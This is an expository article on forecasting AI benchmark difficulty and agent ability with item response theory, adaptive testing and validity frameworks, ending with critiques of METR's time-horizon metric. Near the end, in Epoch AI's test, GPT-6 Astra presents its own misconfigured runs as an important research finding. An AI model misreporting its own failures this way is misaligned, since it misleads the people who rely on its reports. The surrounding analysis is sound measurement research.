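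In the studies Peters and colleagues reviewed, the correlation between predicted and actual difficulty ranged from 0.04 to 0.87 and averaged 0.55, which corresponds to explaining about 30% of the variation. *R*² averaged 0.48 across the 13 studies that reported it. These figures use the best result from each study, so a typical attempt would do worse. Peters and colleagues also found that hand-made features remained competitive with embeddings. In one study, a linear regression on a few linguistic features had about half the error of one on 768 embedding values.

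Results depend heavily on the exam. The correlation of 0.87 came from mathematics and reading questions for American children from kindergarten to fifth grade, with features rated by GPT-4o. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the winner of a 2024 competition achieved a correlation of only 0.27, and its typical error was only 4% smaller than the error from guessing the average.

Newer language models are better at predicting the difficulty of medical questions, even without training for that task. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, asked Claude Opus 5 to rate the difficulty of held-out questions. Its ratings had a rank correlation with actual difficulty of 0.44 on the medical licensing exam and 0.49 on an exam for physician assistants.

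They also showed Claude Opus 5 other questions with their real difficulties and had it write a rubric explaining the differences. In the rubric, Claude Opus 5 attributed difficulty to misleading clues and closely competing options, and gave little weight to the length of the question. With the rubric, it ranked questions less accurately, with correlations falling to 0.436 and 0.476, and the other four commercial systems also got worse on both exams. The rubric did lead the systems to use more of the rating scale, which usually improved agreement on broad levels of difficulty.

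### Separate abilities for the language model and the scaffold

A forecast also needs an ability, which a newly assembled agent doesn't have. Truong and colleagues had predicted the abilities of language models from the amount of computing used to train them, but many developers don't disclose this. Ge and colleagues instead split an agent into its language model *m* and the scaffold *s* around it. Each part gets its own ability, and the two add up:

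$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m + \theta_s - b_j)}}$$

Leaderboards rarely include the same agents, but they often share language models or scaffolds, so this formula can put several benchmarks on one scale. In a fit to all four benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an ability of 2.61 and the scaffold Claude Code had −0.71, for a total of 1.89. The average difficulty, excluding tasks that no agent solved, was −0.87 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 on SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 on GSO. The formula gives this agent a 94% chance of solving a task of average difficulty on SWE-bench Verified, 82% on SWE-bench Pro and 27% on GSO, although the data included no results for Claude Code on any of the three.

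For new pairings of a familiar language model and a familiar scaffold, the AUC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Predicting each task's average success rate gave AUCs of 0.852 and 0.839. These figures are much higher than those for new tasks because other agents had already attempted the tasks, so only the new pairing's ability was uncertain.

The evidence that language model ability and scaffold ability should be added together is weaker. When the researchers used the larger or the smaller of the two abilities instead of their sum, the AUC for held-out results on SWE-bench Verified only fell from 0.939 to 0.937. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, each language model appeared with about three scaffolds on average, which leaves little chance to detect whether a scaffold suits some language models better than others. 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once in the data,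 so their ability estimates are unreliable. Ge and Kryvosheieva's group expect the formula to work less well as developers train language models for particular scaffolds.

### Adaptive testing

Once an evaluator has task difficulties and a rough estimate of an agent's ability, a few well-chosen tasks can replace most of a benchmark. Computerised adaptive testing, which the GRE has used for years, picks each question based on the answers so far. Under the Rasch model, the information from a task is *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of success. This is 0.25 at a 50% chance and about 0.05 at 95%, so one well-matched task gives about as much information as five very easy ones. The evaluator therefore updates the ability estimate after each result and chooses the remaining task whose difficulty is closest to it.

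Ge and Kryvosheieva's group tested 30 held-out agents on SWE-bench Verified, using the summed abilities of each agent's language model and scaffold as a starting estimate. Before the agent had attempted any tasks, this estimate differed by 0.79 on average from the ability estimated on the full benchmark. An error of that size would change a predicted 50% chance of solving a task to 69%. An evaluator who started with almost no information and chose tasks at random needed about 10 tasks to match this accuracy. By around 40 tasks the methods gave similar results, so the starting estimate is most useful to someone who can run only a few tasks.

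In simulations by Truong and Tu's group, adaptive selection needed an average of 53% fewer questions than random selection, and up to 86% fewer, to reach a reliability of 0.95. At that reliability, estimation error accounts for 5% of the variation in estimated abilities.

Their result that 31 questions are enough on the safety benchmark AIR-Bench is hard to reconcile with their own description. Under the Rasch model, 31 answers provide at most 7.75 units of information. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1, as in their simulations, reliability could be at most about 0.89, and reaching 0.95 would take at least 76 questions. For comparison, the roadmap by Truong and colleagues cites a reading test for people that reached a reliability of 0.9 with 75 adaptively chosen questions instead of 125 random ones.

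Adaptive testing is less efficient when task difficulties are only predicted, because a failure may mean that the task was harder than expected. A task matched to the agent's ability then provides about 1/(1 + σ²/2.89) times as much information as it would if its difficulty were known, by the same approximation that gave the 78% forecast, where σ is the standard deviation of the residual. If σ is 2.1, that is about 40%, so the evaluator needs about two and a half times as many tasks for the same precision.

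Adding tasks doesn't correct the ability estimate if the predicted difficulties are all wrong in the same direction. If the regression underestimates the difficulty of every task in a new benchmark by 1 unit, the agent's estimated ability will be 1 unit too low however many tasks it attempts. To detect this error, the evaluator can run a few agents of known ability on some of the new tasks.

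## Whether a feature has the same effect across tasks and systems

Trial runs with a few familiar agents may not reveal that a feature matters more for some kinds of task than for others. Suppose each named person, place or substance adds 0.4 units of difficulty to a science question but nothing to a history question. A regression on equal numbers of both would give each name a weight of about 0.2. It would therefore add 1 unit to a question with five names, but the correct amount is 2 in science and 0 in history. If a system's forecast chance of success were 50% on both questions, its true chance would be 27% in science and 73% in history.

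Psychometricians call a weight invariant if it is the same in every group of tasks. Evaluators can also check whether each task is equally hard for different groups of systems, and whether one ability is enough to explain the results. These are separate matters. Names might make science questions harder for all systems alike, in which case the weights would differ between subjects even though every question had a single difficulty. (A weight can also change along the range of one feature, as Nguyen and Fithian found for human times between 2 and 30 minutes.)

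### Science and other subjects on MMLU

Paquin and Jain compared feature weights between two groups of MMLU questions, using difficulties they had estimated from 1,000 open-weight systems. Their nine text features include reasoning depth, named-entity density, vocabulary rarity and the distance between grammatically linked words. They fitted one regression to the 3,153 questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and another to the 10,889 questions in other subjects. MMLU's designers had already sorted the subjects, so the researchers could not choose a division that suited their hypothesis.

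The features predicted little of the difficulty in either group. The table gives the share of variance explained in cross-validation, where the regression predicts the difficulty of questions left out of the fit.

| Information used | All questions | STEM | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Nine text features | 3.3% | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| Text encoder | 12.7% | 13.3% | 11.1% |
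| Name of the subject | 13.5% | 12.5% | 12.0% |

The text encoder is a small neural network that turns the question and its answer options into an embedding. Paquin and Jain treat its result as the most anyone could predict from the text. That seems too strong, since adding the subject's name to the embedding raised the figure to 16%, and a larger encoder might raise it further.

Weights differed most clearly for named entities. In STEM, a one-standard-deviation increase in their density went with a 0.14-standard-deviation increase in difficulty, or roughly 0.3 units. In other subjects it made no detectable difference. Paquin and Jain suggest that an entity in a science question is often one more condition to satisfy, while an entity in a history question helps the system recall the answer. But spaCy, the program they used to find entities, also labels numbers and quantities by default, so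 in STEM the feature may partly measure how much arithmetic a question contains, which could also explain the difference.

The strength of the evidence depends on what counts as an independent observation. Questions in the same subject share sources, authors and style, so the effective sample size is closer to 57, the number of subjects, than to 14,042, the number of questions. When the researchers treated every question as independent, five of the nine weights differed between the groups, even after a correction for nine comparisons. Under the strictest method, which simulates new data one whole subject at a time, only the weight for named entities still differed (*p* = 0.014).

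The evidence from the joint test of whether all nine weights are equal in the two groups weakened in the same way. The *p*-value was about 10⁻²⁵ when questions were treated as independent and 0.060 with the strictest method, meaning that differences at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time if the weights were equal. A large benchmark doesn't always lead the test to reject equality. On HellaSwag, where systems choose the best ending for a passage, the text features had similar weights for passages from video captions and from how-to articles (*p* = 0.89).

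Paquin and Jain would have preferred to estimate the weights inside the response model, with a residual for each question and a shared effect for each subject, but they couldn't get a trustworthy fit. The residuals had a standard deviation of 4.93, more than twice that of the difficulties, and two of the nine differences between groups changed sign when the software ran for longer.

### Whether MMLU mainly measures retrieval

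Paquin and Jain conclude from this audit that the overall MMLU score mainly measures how well a system retrieves facts rather than how well it reasons, but their own figures give limited support for this conclusion.

The researchers fitted a response model with separate abilities for STEM and other subjects, and the two abilities correlated at 0.965. This model predicted held-out answers better than a model with one ability, but the improvement was very small, equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 70% to 70.02%. The researchers could detect it because they had about 700,000 held-out answers.

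The practical consequences are also modest. Of the 50 systems with the best overall scores, 11 were outside the top 50 on the 19 STEM subjects. But about as many, on average, were outside the top 50 on 19 subjects drawn at random. A few systems do perform unevenly across subjects. Qwen2-72B's STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations above its ability in other subjects, so someone choosing a system for calculations should still look at the STEM score.

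The split between STEM and other subjects also doesn't cleanly separate reasoning from retrieval. The researchers acknowledge that college biology counts as STEM but requires a lot of recall, while formal logic counts as non-STEM. Each group mixes the two abilities, so the correlation of 0.965 doesn't show that reasoning and retrieval are nearly the same either. Their measure of reasoning depth had almost identical weights in the two groups, 0.060 in STEM and 0.062 elsewhere, which is some evidence against the view that only STEM questions depend on reasoning.

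MMLU may well be mostly a test of knowledge, but the nine features can't settle the question because they leave about 97% of the variation in difficulty unexplained. Paquin and Jain cite better evidence from an experiment by the designers of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Asking systems to reason step by step did not improve their MMLU scores and sometimes lowered them, though it helped a lot on MMLU-Pro.

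### How guessing can imitate an interaction

The guessing floor can make a feature seem to have different effects on strong and weak systems. Suppose a deeper chain of reasoning makes four-option questions exactly 1 unit harder for every system. A strong system's ability might go from 2 units above a question's difficulty to 1 unit above it, and a weak system's from 2 units below to 3 units below. With a guessing rate of 25%, the strong system's chance of success falls from 91% to 80% and the weak system's from 34% to 29%. In log-odds, these are drops of 0.95 and 0.25. An analyst who ignored guessing would conclude that reasoning depth affects the strong system almost four times as much.

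Paquin and Jain ran into this problem when they fitted a separate regression for each system, with success on STEM questions as the outcome and reasoning depth as the feature. The slopes correlated with ability at −0.77, so stronger systems seemed far more sensitive to depth. They then simulated answers from a response model with a guessing floor and no interaction, and applied the same procedure. The correlation was −0.90, stronger than in the real data.

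They therefore put the interaction inside the response model, before the guessing floor:

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{-\eta_{ij}}}, \qquad \eta_{ij} = a_j(\theta_i - b_j) + (\gamma_0 + \gamma_1\theta_i)\,W_j$$

*W* is the reasoning depth in standard deviations, γ₀ is its effect on a system of average ability, and γ₁ is the change in that effect for each extra unit of ability. The estimates were −0.30 for γ₀ and −0.086 for γ₁. If a system has a 62.5% chance of correctly answering a question of average depth, halfway between guessing and certainty, one more standard deviation of depth would lower that chance to 57% for a system of ability 0 and to 54% for one of ability 2.

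Stronger systems seem to lose slightly more from added depth. The researchers advise readers to rely on the sign and rough size of γ₁, because their fitting method understates uncertainty. The floor of exactly 25% is also an assumption, and it may not hold because a tempting wrong option can push weak systems' scores below chance.

### Tasks that favour some systems

A task shows differential item functioning (DIF) if equally able systems from different groups have different chances of success on it. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* gives a reason to expect DIF.

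According to that 2025 paper, fine-tuning a system on legal questions would raise its MMLU score without making it more intelligent in general. MMLU's law questions would then be easier for it than for other systems of the same general ability.

To detect DIF, analysts usually sort the systems into bands of similar ability and compare the groups within each band. If 80% of the Llama systems in a band pass a question and 50% of the Yi systems do, the odds of passing are 4 to 1 for Llama and 1 to 1 for Yi, so the odds ratio is 4. The Mantel–Haenszel method averages these ratios over all the bands. It can only find questions that favour one group more or less than the rest of the test does. If every question favoured Llama systems equally, they would appear to have more ability.

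Paquin and Jain applied this method to MMLU with Llama systems as the reference group. They found moderate or large DIF on 43% of the questions for Mixtral systems, 45% for Solar and 30% for Yi. Many systems within a family are closely related, so some of these differences may be quirks of one base system. Question difficulty also shifted between generations. Difficulty estimates from 99 early systems correlated at 0.83 with estimates from 606 recent ones, but the correlation would have been about 0.97 if sampling error were the only source of disagreement.

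DIF on many questions need not change a ranking much, because the advantages can cancel out. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured how DIF affects rankings on five benchmarks. They split the systems in half by uploader, used one half to find the questions with the least DIF between families, and ranked the other half on only those questions. The overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places. Random sets of questions with the same length, subjects and mix of difficulty typically reversed only 11% to 25% of these pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the two rates were about equal.

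Differences between families account for only part of the extra reversals, since pairs of models from the same family also swapped order about 10 percentage points more often than they did with random questions. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks. Two language models compared 250 questions that had strong DIF with 250 similar questions that didn't, and found no reliable difference in content. An evaluator would therefore struggle to predict from recorded features which questions favour which family.

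Translation can change a question's difficulty too. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compares the results of about 100 small open systems on translated and English versions of the same questions. To separate changes in individual questions from the overall difficulty of a language, the study assumes that translation did not change the difficulty of the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty ranks. Relative to these, 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the MMLU questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. For MMLU in Swahili, the figure was 69%.

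Discrimination was much less stable across languages than difficulty. On a scale where 1 means that all the languages rank the mathematics problems identically, agreement was about 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. This matters when evaluators use discrimination to choose questions for a short test. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) chose questions using 14 systems from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked three systems from other families. The ranking was perfect in five comparisons and roughly reversed in two. The reversals show that discrimination sometimes doesn't carry over to new systems. The perfect rankings are weak evidence that it does, because three systems have only six possible orders.

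### One ability or several

Systems that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 systems' scores on 10 benchmarks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), in 2023 Burnell and colleagues identified three factors in the results of 29 systems, and in 2024 Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one factor may dominate because language models all learn mainly by predicting internet text.

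A dominant factor can also come from testing very weak and very strong systems together. Suppose a system's reasoning and knowledge each equal its general ability plus a separate part with a standard deviation of 0.5. If general ability has a standard deviation of 2, reasoning and knowledge correlate at 0.94. Among systems whose general ability has a standard deviation of only 0.5, they correlate at 0.50. Paquin and Jain's systems ranged from 3 million to over 180 billion parameters, so their correlation of 0.965 may be weak evidence about the differences among the best few systems.

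Some evidence suggests that abilities become more distinct on harder tasks and in newer systems. On *PetriBench* (2026), a set of reasoning tasks about changing states, the main component explained less of the variation on harder tasks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the main component explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks for eight systems released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for four systems released from September 2024 onwards. The newer group included systems trained to reason at length, which may be more specialised. But with only four systems, one unusual profile could explain the whole drop, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

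For forecasting, extra abilities are worth including if they improve predictions on new kinds of task. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested this with 65 systems and 163 sets of questions. Their response model has one general ability and three further ones. After a system had answered 16 well-chosen questions, the model predicted its accuracy on 112 unseen sets with an average error below 7 percentage points. When the researchers fixed the questions in advance, a one-ability model predicted about as well as the four-ability model with up to 32 questions, but less well with more. Answers to so few fixed questions seem to reveal little beyond a system's general ability.

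### A case for two planning abilities

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* argues that planning involves two distinct abilities. It uses ACPBench-Hard, a set of questions about formal planning problems, with 130 questions of each of eight types. Some types concern a single step, such as listing the actions possible now or working out the result of an action. Others concern all possible sequences of actions, such as whether a fact can become true or an action can become possible, or which facts must be true at some point in any successful plan.

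Nine open-weight systems answered under three conditions: directly, with step-by-step reasoning, and as an agent that could keep notes in files. The researchers treated each of the 27 pairings of system and condition as a separate respondent. They compared response models with one to four abilities, combined by an additive or a product rule. The table shows the typical probability that each response model gave to held-out results, and the AIC, a score that is lower for better fit and higher for extra parameters, so lower is better.

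| Abilities | Rule | Probability given to held-out results | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 70.0% | 21,245 |
| 2 | Additive | 70.3% | 23,033 |
| 2 | Product | 72.3% | 20,978 |
| 3 | Product | 72.6% | 22,824 |
| 4 | Product | 72.7% | 24,773 |

The researchers chose the model with two abilities and the product rule, which had the lowest AIC. Adding more abilities hardly improved the predictions. They also cite the BIC, a similar score whose penalty grows with the sample size. Their BIC figures correspond to a sample size of nine, the number of systems. If the formula instead used 27, the number of respondents, a model with one ability would have the best BIC.

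The additive model was a weak baseline because it gives the two abilities equal weights. Only their sum affects its predictions, so it can make only the same predictions as the one-ability model. Fairer comparisons would be a model that lets each kind of question weight the abilities differently, and a one-ability model that gives each kind its own discrimination. Without these comparisons, the product model's better predictions are only moderate evidence for two abilities.

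The researchers call the abilities operational reasoning and structural enumeration. Checking a plan for invalid steps and working out the result of an action were harder in terms of operational reasoning, while questions about what could ever happen were harder in terms of structural enumeration. In a later fit with 11 systems, operational ability rose steeply with a system's size and with step-by-step reasoning, but structural ability barely changed.

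That contrast partly depends on the product rule. With step-by-step reasoning, average accuracy was 29% on questions about whether a fact can become true, but Qwen3.5-27B, one of the two largest systems, reached 57%. Larger systems can evidently do better on structural questions, and the fitted model attributes the improvement to operational ability. Nearly every system fails the questions about whether an action can become possible, so those questions give little information either way.

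Before fitting the models, the researchers also recorded 17 features of the eight kinds of question. Structural difficulty correlated at 0.50 with needing to search through possible states and at −0.50 with needing to check a given claim. All 130 questions of a kind share the same feature values, so these correlations rest on eight kinds of question rather than 1,040 independent tasks. Features that vary between individual questions were less informative. The number of choices correlated at only 0.16 with structural difficulty, and questions with longer plans were structurally easier.

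Offering answer options helped most on structurally difficult questions. With multiple choice, accuracy rose from 3% to 66% on questions about whether an action can become possible, far more than guessing would explain. But accuracy also rose from 16% to 79% on listing the currently possible actions, a task the researchers class as mainly operational.

In the most direct test, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the facts that could become true, so it did not have to enumerate them itself. Its accuracy on questions about such facts rose from 57% to 70%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and a false list lowered accuracy well below its level without a list. Similar help barely changed the results on the other two structural kinds, which went from 54% to 52% and from 7% to 10%. This suggests that a lack of enumeration was not what held the system back on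 all three kinds.

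## From ability estimates to claims about other work

A planning ability estimated from ACPBench-Hard summarises how a system did on formal puzzles. A software company might want to know whether the same system can plan the replacement of the company's billing software, a very different task. Claiming that it can requires further evidence, and psychologists have worked out in some detail what kind of evidence such claims need.

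Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in 1989 that validity is a property of an interpretation of test scores, not of the test itself. A written exam on traffic rules may be good evidence that someone knows the rules but poor evidence that they can park. Anyone judging whether the exam is valid must therefore first state what they want to conclude from it.

Michael Kane, another measurement researcher, turned this idea into a procedure. The tester writes down every inference between the score and the conclusion, then looks for evidence for each. Suppose a system passes half of a set of eight-hour programming tasks, and a manager decides to give it all such work. The manager has made four inferences:

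- **Scoring:** a pass means that the solution is correct.
- **Generalisation:** the system would pass about half of other tasks from the same source.
- **Extrapolation:** it would do about as well on the company's own work.
- **Decision:** a 50% success rate is good enough to hand the work over.

The conclusion fails if any of these is wrong. METR's confidence intervals concern only generalisation, because the bootstrap redraws tasks from METR's own set.

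Many benchmark designers don't report how uncertain their results are. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare systems. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) checked 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate.

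### What a test draws on and what its scores predict

In 1983 Embretson distinguished two kinds of evidence about a test. Construct representation is evidence about the processes, strategies and information people use to solve the test's items. Nomothetic span is evidence about what else the scores correlate with, such as grades or performance at work.

A researcher can know what makes a test's questions hard without knowing whether its scores predict performance at other work, and the reverse is also possible. Weights for the number of digits and carries show what makes a sum hard, but not whether people who are good at sums make good bookkeepers. A vocabulary test might predict success as a bookkeeper even if nobody understands why.

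Designs based on task features mainly provide evidence of construct representation. This evidence is good when the designer varies each feature separately, as in *CogniLoad*. It is weaker when the feature is human completion time, which predicts difficulty without identifying any process. ADeLe's forecasts for unfamiliar benchmarks are a step towards evidence of nomothetic span, but they relate test results only to other test results.

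To find out whether an ability estimate predicts useful work, an evaluator has to measure the work too. A high correlation across systems from several years would be weak evidence, because almost everything about AI systems has improved over that time. Comparing systems released at about the same time is more informative.

### Five questions about an anchored scale

Nguyen and Fithian use the term "capability anchoring" for expressing ability in the units of an outside feature, as METR does with human time. They propose five questions for any scale of this kind:

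1. Do the tasks represent the real tasks that the claim is about?
2. Do one ability per system and one difficulty per task describe the results well, or would a more complex response model fit significantly better?
3. Does the outside feature have the same objective meaning for every task, does that meaning matter for the claim, and are the measurements accurate?
4. Does the feature predict difficulty?
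5. Does the same difference in the feature mean the same difference in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

They tested METR's data only on the last two questions, and assumed favourable answers to the others. The claim that a system with an eight-hour horizon can do a day's engineering work holds up fairly well on those two questions, because human time predicts difficulty well across METR's tasks and eight hours is far from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

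Even a straight-line relationship would not make equal steps equally important. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of capability. A doubling from four hours to eight might change little about how a company works, and the next doubling might change a lot.

A single ability estimate summarizes the strongest systems less precisely than their overall scores suggest. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On an index of software benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. The software scores are more relevant when choosing a system for engineering.

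A bigger problem is that the amount of work in "a day" depends on who is doing it. METR's human times come mostly from contractors who had never seen the project. On tasks from METR's own codebase, its staff were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. At those ratios, eight hours of a contractor's time corresponds to 27 to 96 minutes for someone who knows the code. The contractor is a fair comparison for a system that also starts without context, but a company thinking of replacing its own engineers would be comparing the system with the faster group.

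### Whether the tasks are a fair sample

METR's tasks are not a random sample of engineers' work. According to METR's January 2026 statement of the metric's limits, its designers mostly make tasks that systems can't do yet but may manage in a year or two. They also need tasks that a program can score, and developers can train systems on any task of that kind. To avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, and that is hard to do, according to the statement.

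The 2025 study listed other differences from ordinary work. Its tasks involve no other people or agents and rarely require conserving a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. The environment also changes only when the system changes it. When METR enlarged the set in January 2026, the estimated trend changed, which showed why it is important to define the distribution of tasks a horizon describes.

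The best available check comes from work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how the company's agents perform on its own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help.

By METR's formula, a system with a 27-hour horizon and a slope of 1 should pass about 90% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents may not have had horizons that long, but METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for the best system in March, and even that implies an 80% pass rate. A 46% pass rate on three-hour tasks corresponds to a horizon of only about two and a half hours.

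The agents' success rates also varied widely around the average. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained systems. If both kinds of task take people equally long, and assuming a slope of 1, the agents' horizon for checking training runs is about 11 times their horizon for inference code. A single horizon for "AI research" would not accurately describe either kind of task.

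Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success. He converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons and found that these horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for the same systems and 41 times longer than Google's. The conversion itself adds uncertainty.

Measuring the gap at 80% success also makes it larger. Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's tasks. If that horizon and the 46% describe the same kind of work, the success curve has a slope of about 0.57 and reaches 50% at a little over two hours. If the METR curve has a slope of 1, a 33-fold gap at 80% success would then be about 12-fold at 50%.

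Some real tasks may also be impossible as assigned, an objection Naam addresses. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a system would have to pass 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 1, its 80% horizon would be a quarter as long, with no difference in ability. METR's tasks have been through checks that ordinary assignments never get, so part of the gap may reflect poor instructions rather than weak systems. Still, the lower figures are the relevant ones for predicting results at a company, because they reflect the assignments it actually gives.

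### Beyond the longest task

METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, and by February 2026 METR (2026) had said that it needed longer ones. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may rise at a different rate on longer tasks. If it rises twice as steeply with the logarithm of human time beyond 27 hours, and ability keeps growing at its current rate, the horizon would double every 7.2 months beyond that point instead of every 3.6. It would then reach a working month of 167 hours around June 2028 instead of September 2027. We can't tell from results on shorter tasks which of these dates is right.

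For very long tasks, even the meaning of the horizon is unclear. Most projects that take people months involve colleagues and feedback, but METR's tasks are all self-contained and none includes repeated exchanges with a person. In its January statement, METR asked what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that the system matches a person who gets regular comments from a manager, or that it does the whole job alone. METR's tasks provide no basis for choosing between these interpretations.

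Forecasts that depend on such horizons have the same problem. In the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one setting controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. According to METR, changing that setting can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value.

### Passing the scorer and doing usable work

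Automatic scoring favours tasks with a definite right answer. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress may not have accelerated similarly in fields where correctness is harder to verify.

METR tried some of these harder-to-score tasks in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found that public systems usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. The systems did worse on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America reports that in one task, systems designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, systems scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

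The systems are also getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated the designs of newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can apparently meet that bar without being useful to METR's staff. Ratings like these can't be converted into hours, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

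METR doesn't rely on the time horizon alone when it assesses a new system. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, along with a few tests of its own, one of which requires open-ended research and a written report. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial advance over Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the system could fully automate AI research and development.

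Epoch AI tested AI systems on work that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each output by the share of a rubric's requirements it met, using the same requirements that human employees have to meet. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with an average of 65%.

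A score of 65% does not mean that a system can do 65% of the work. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every output. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the systems it was studying. An automatic check that only confirmed that the experiment had run and produced a report might well have passed this work.

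Hong repeated the test in November with newer systems. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six systems met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude systems reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

This comparison between contemporary systems tests nomothetic span, and here the index failed to predict a large difference in the quality of work. The comparison covers only one pair of systems, one employer and a small number of tasks. In October, the two leaders had been close on both measures. An evaluator would need many more such comparisons to say how well the index usually predicts this kind of work.

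The 17-point difference is also hard to convert into a difference in finished tasks. If a task had ten independent requirements, a system with an 82% chance of meeting each one would meet all ten about 14% of the time, and a system with a 65% chance would do so about 1% of the time. Someone would usually need to fix either system's work, though fixing the second system's would probably take longer.

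Epoch AI's choice of tasks also affects the average. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If evaluators remove tasks once systems can do them, the average on the remaining tasks can stay low while systems take over more of the work. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much of the organisation's work AI can do.

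A system that sometimes fails can still save time if someone can check its results quickly. Suppose a person needs eight hours for a task and a system succeeds half the time. If checking takes one hour, and the person does the task from scratch after each failure, the person spends an average of five hours. If checking takes five hours, the average is nine hours, so using the system wastes time. Language models may not be able to do the checking, because the systems in the November test preferred their own output to better human work.

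### Witkin's case against the graph

In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Witkin argued that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from METR's time horizons. Part of his argument is about how realistic the tasks are. In its 2025 study, METR scored its tasks for "messiness", using 16 features of real work that make tasks less tidy. No system passed more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. But if the messier tasks were also longer, their length would explain some of the failures.

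Witkin also suspects that systems had seen some of the answers. He could identify 35 of the study's 46 HCAST task families. Eleven of these had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. Most horizons changed little when METR later left out its public tasks. But Witkin counts more tasks as risky than METR removed, so this check addresses only part of his objection.

Witkin mainly criticizes the human completion times. METR's staff recruited most of the 140 engineers through their own professional networks, and each task's time was based on about three successful attempts on average. METR also paid by the hour, which he says rewarded people for being slow. It offered bonuses for finishing successfully and for being the fastest, but only one person per task could win the speed bonus.

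The incentive is less clear than he suggests. If people finish a task in four hours on average, an engineer paid $75 an hour would get a bonus of $300 for being fastest, which is the hourly rate times the average time. An extra hour earns $75, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the engineer's chance of winning the bonus by less than 25 percentage points. Slowing down would therefore benefit someone with no hope of being fastest but hurt a close competitor.

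Recordings that METR's researchers watched provide better evidence that the times are too long. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An AI system reads instructions in seconds, so these tasks may be easier for it than their human times suggest.

Errors in the human times affect the growth of the horizons only if the errors vary with task length. Witkin thinks they probably do, since a specialist might save little time on a short task and a lot on a long one. Suppose the recorded times are right for 10-minute tasks, but tasks recorded as 10 hours take a specialist two hours. A measured rise in the horizon from 10 minutes to 10 hours would then be a rise from 10 minutes to only two hours, and a doubling time of seven months over that range would become 11.5 months.

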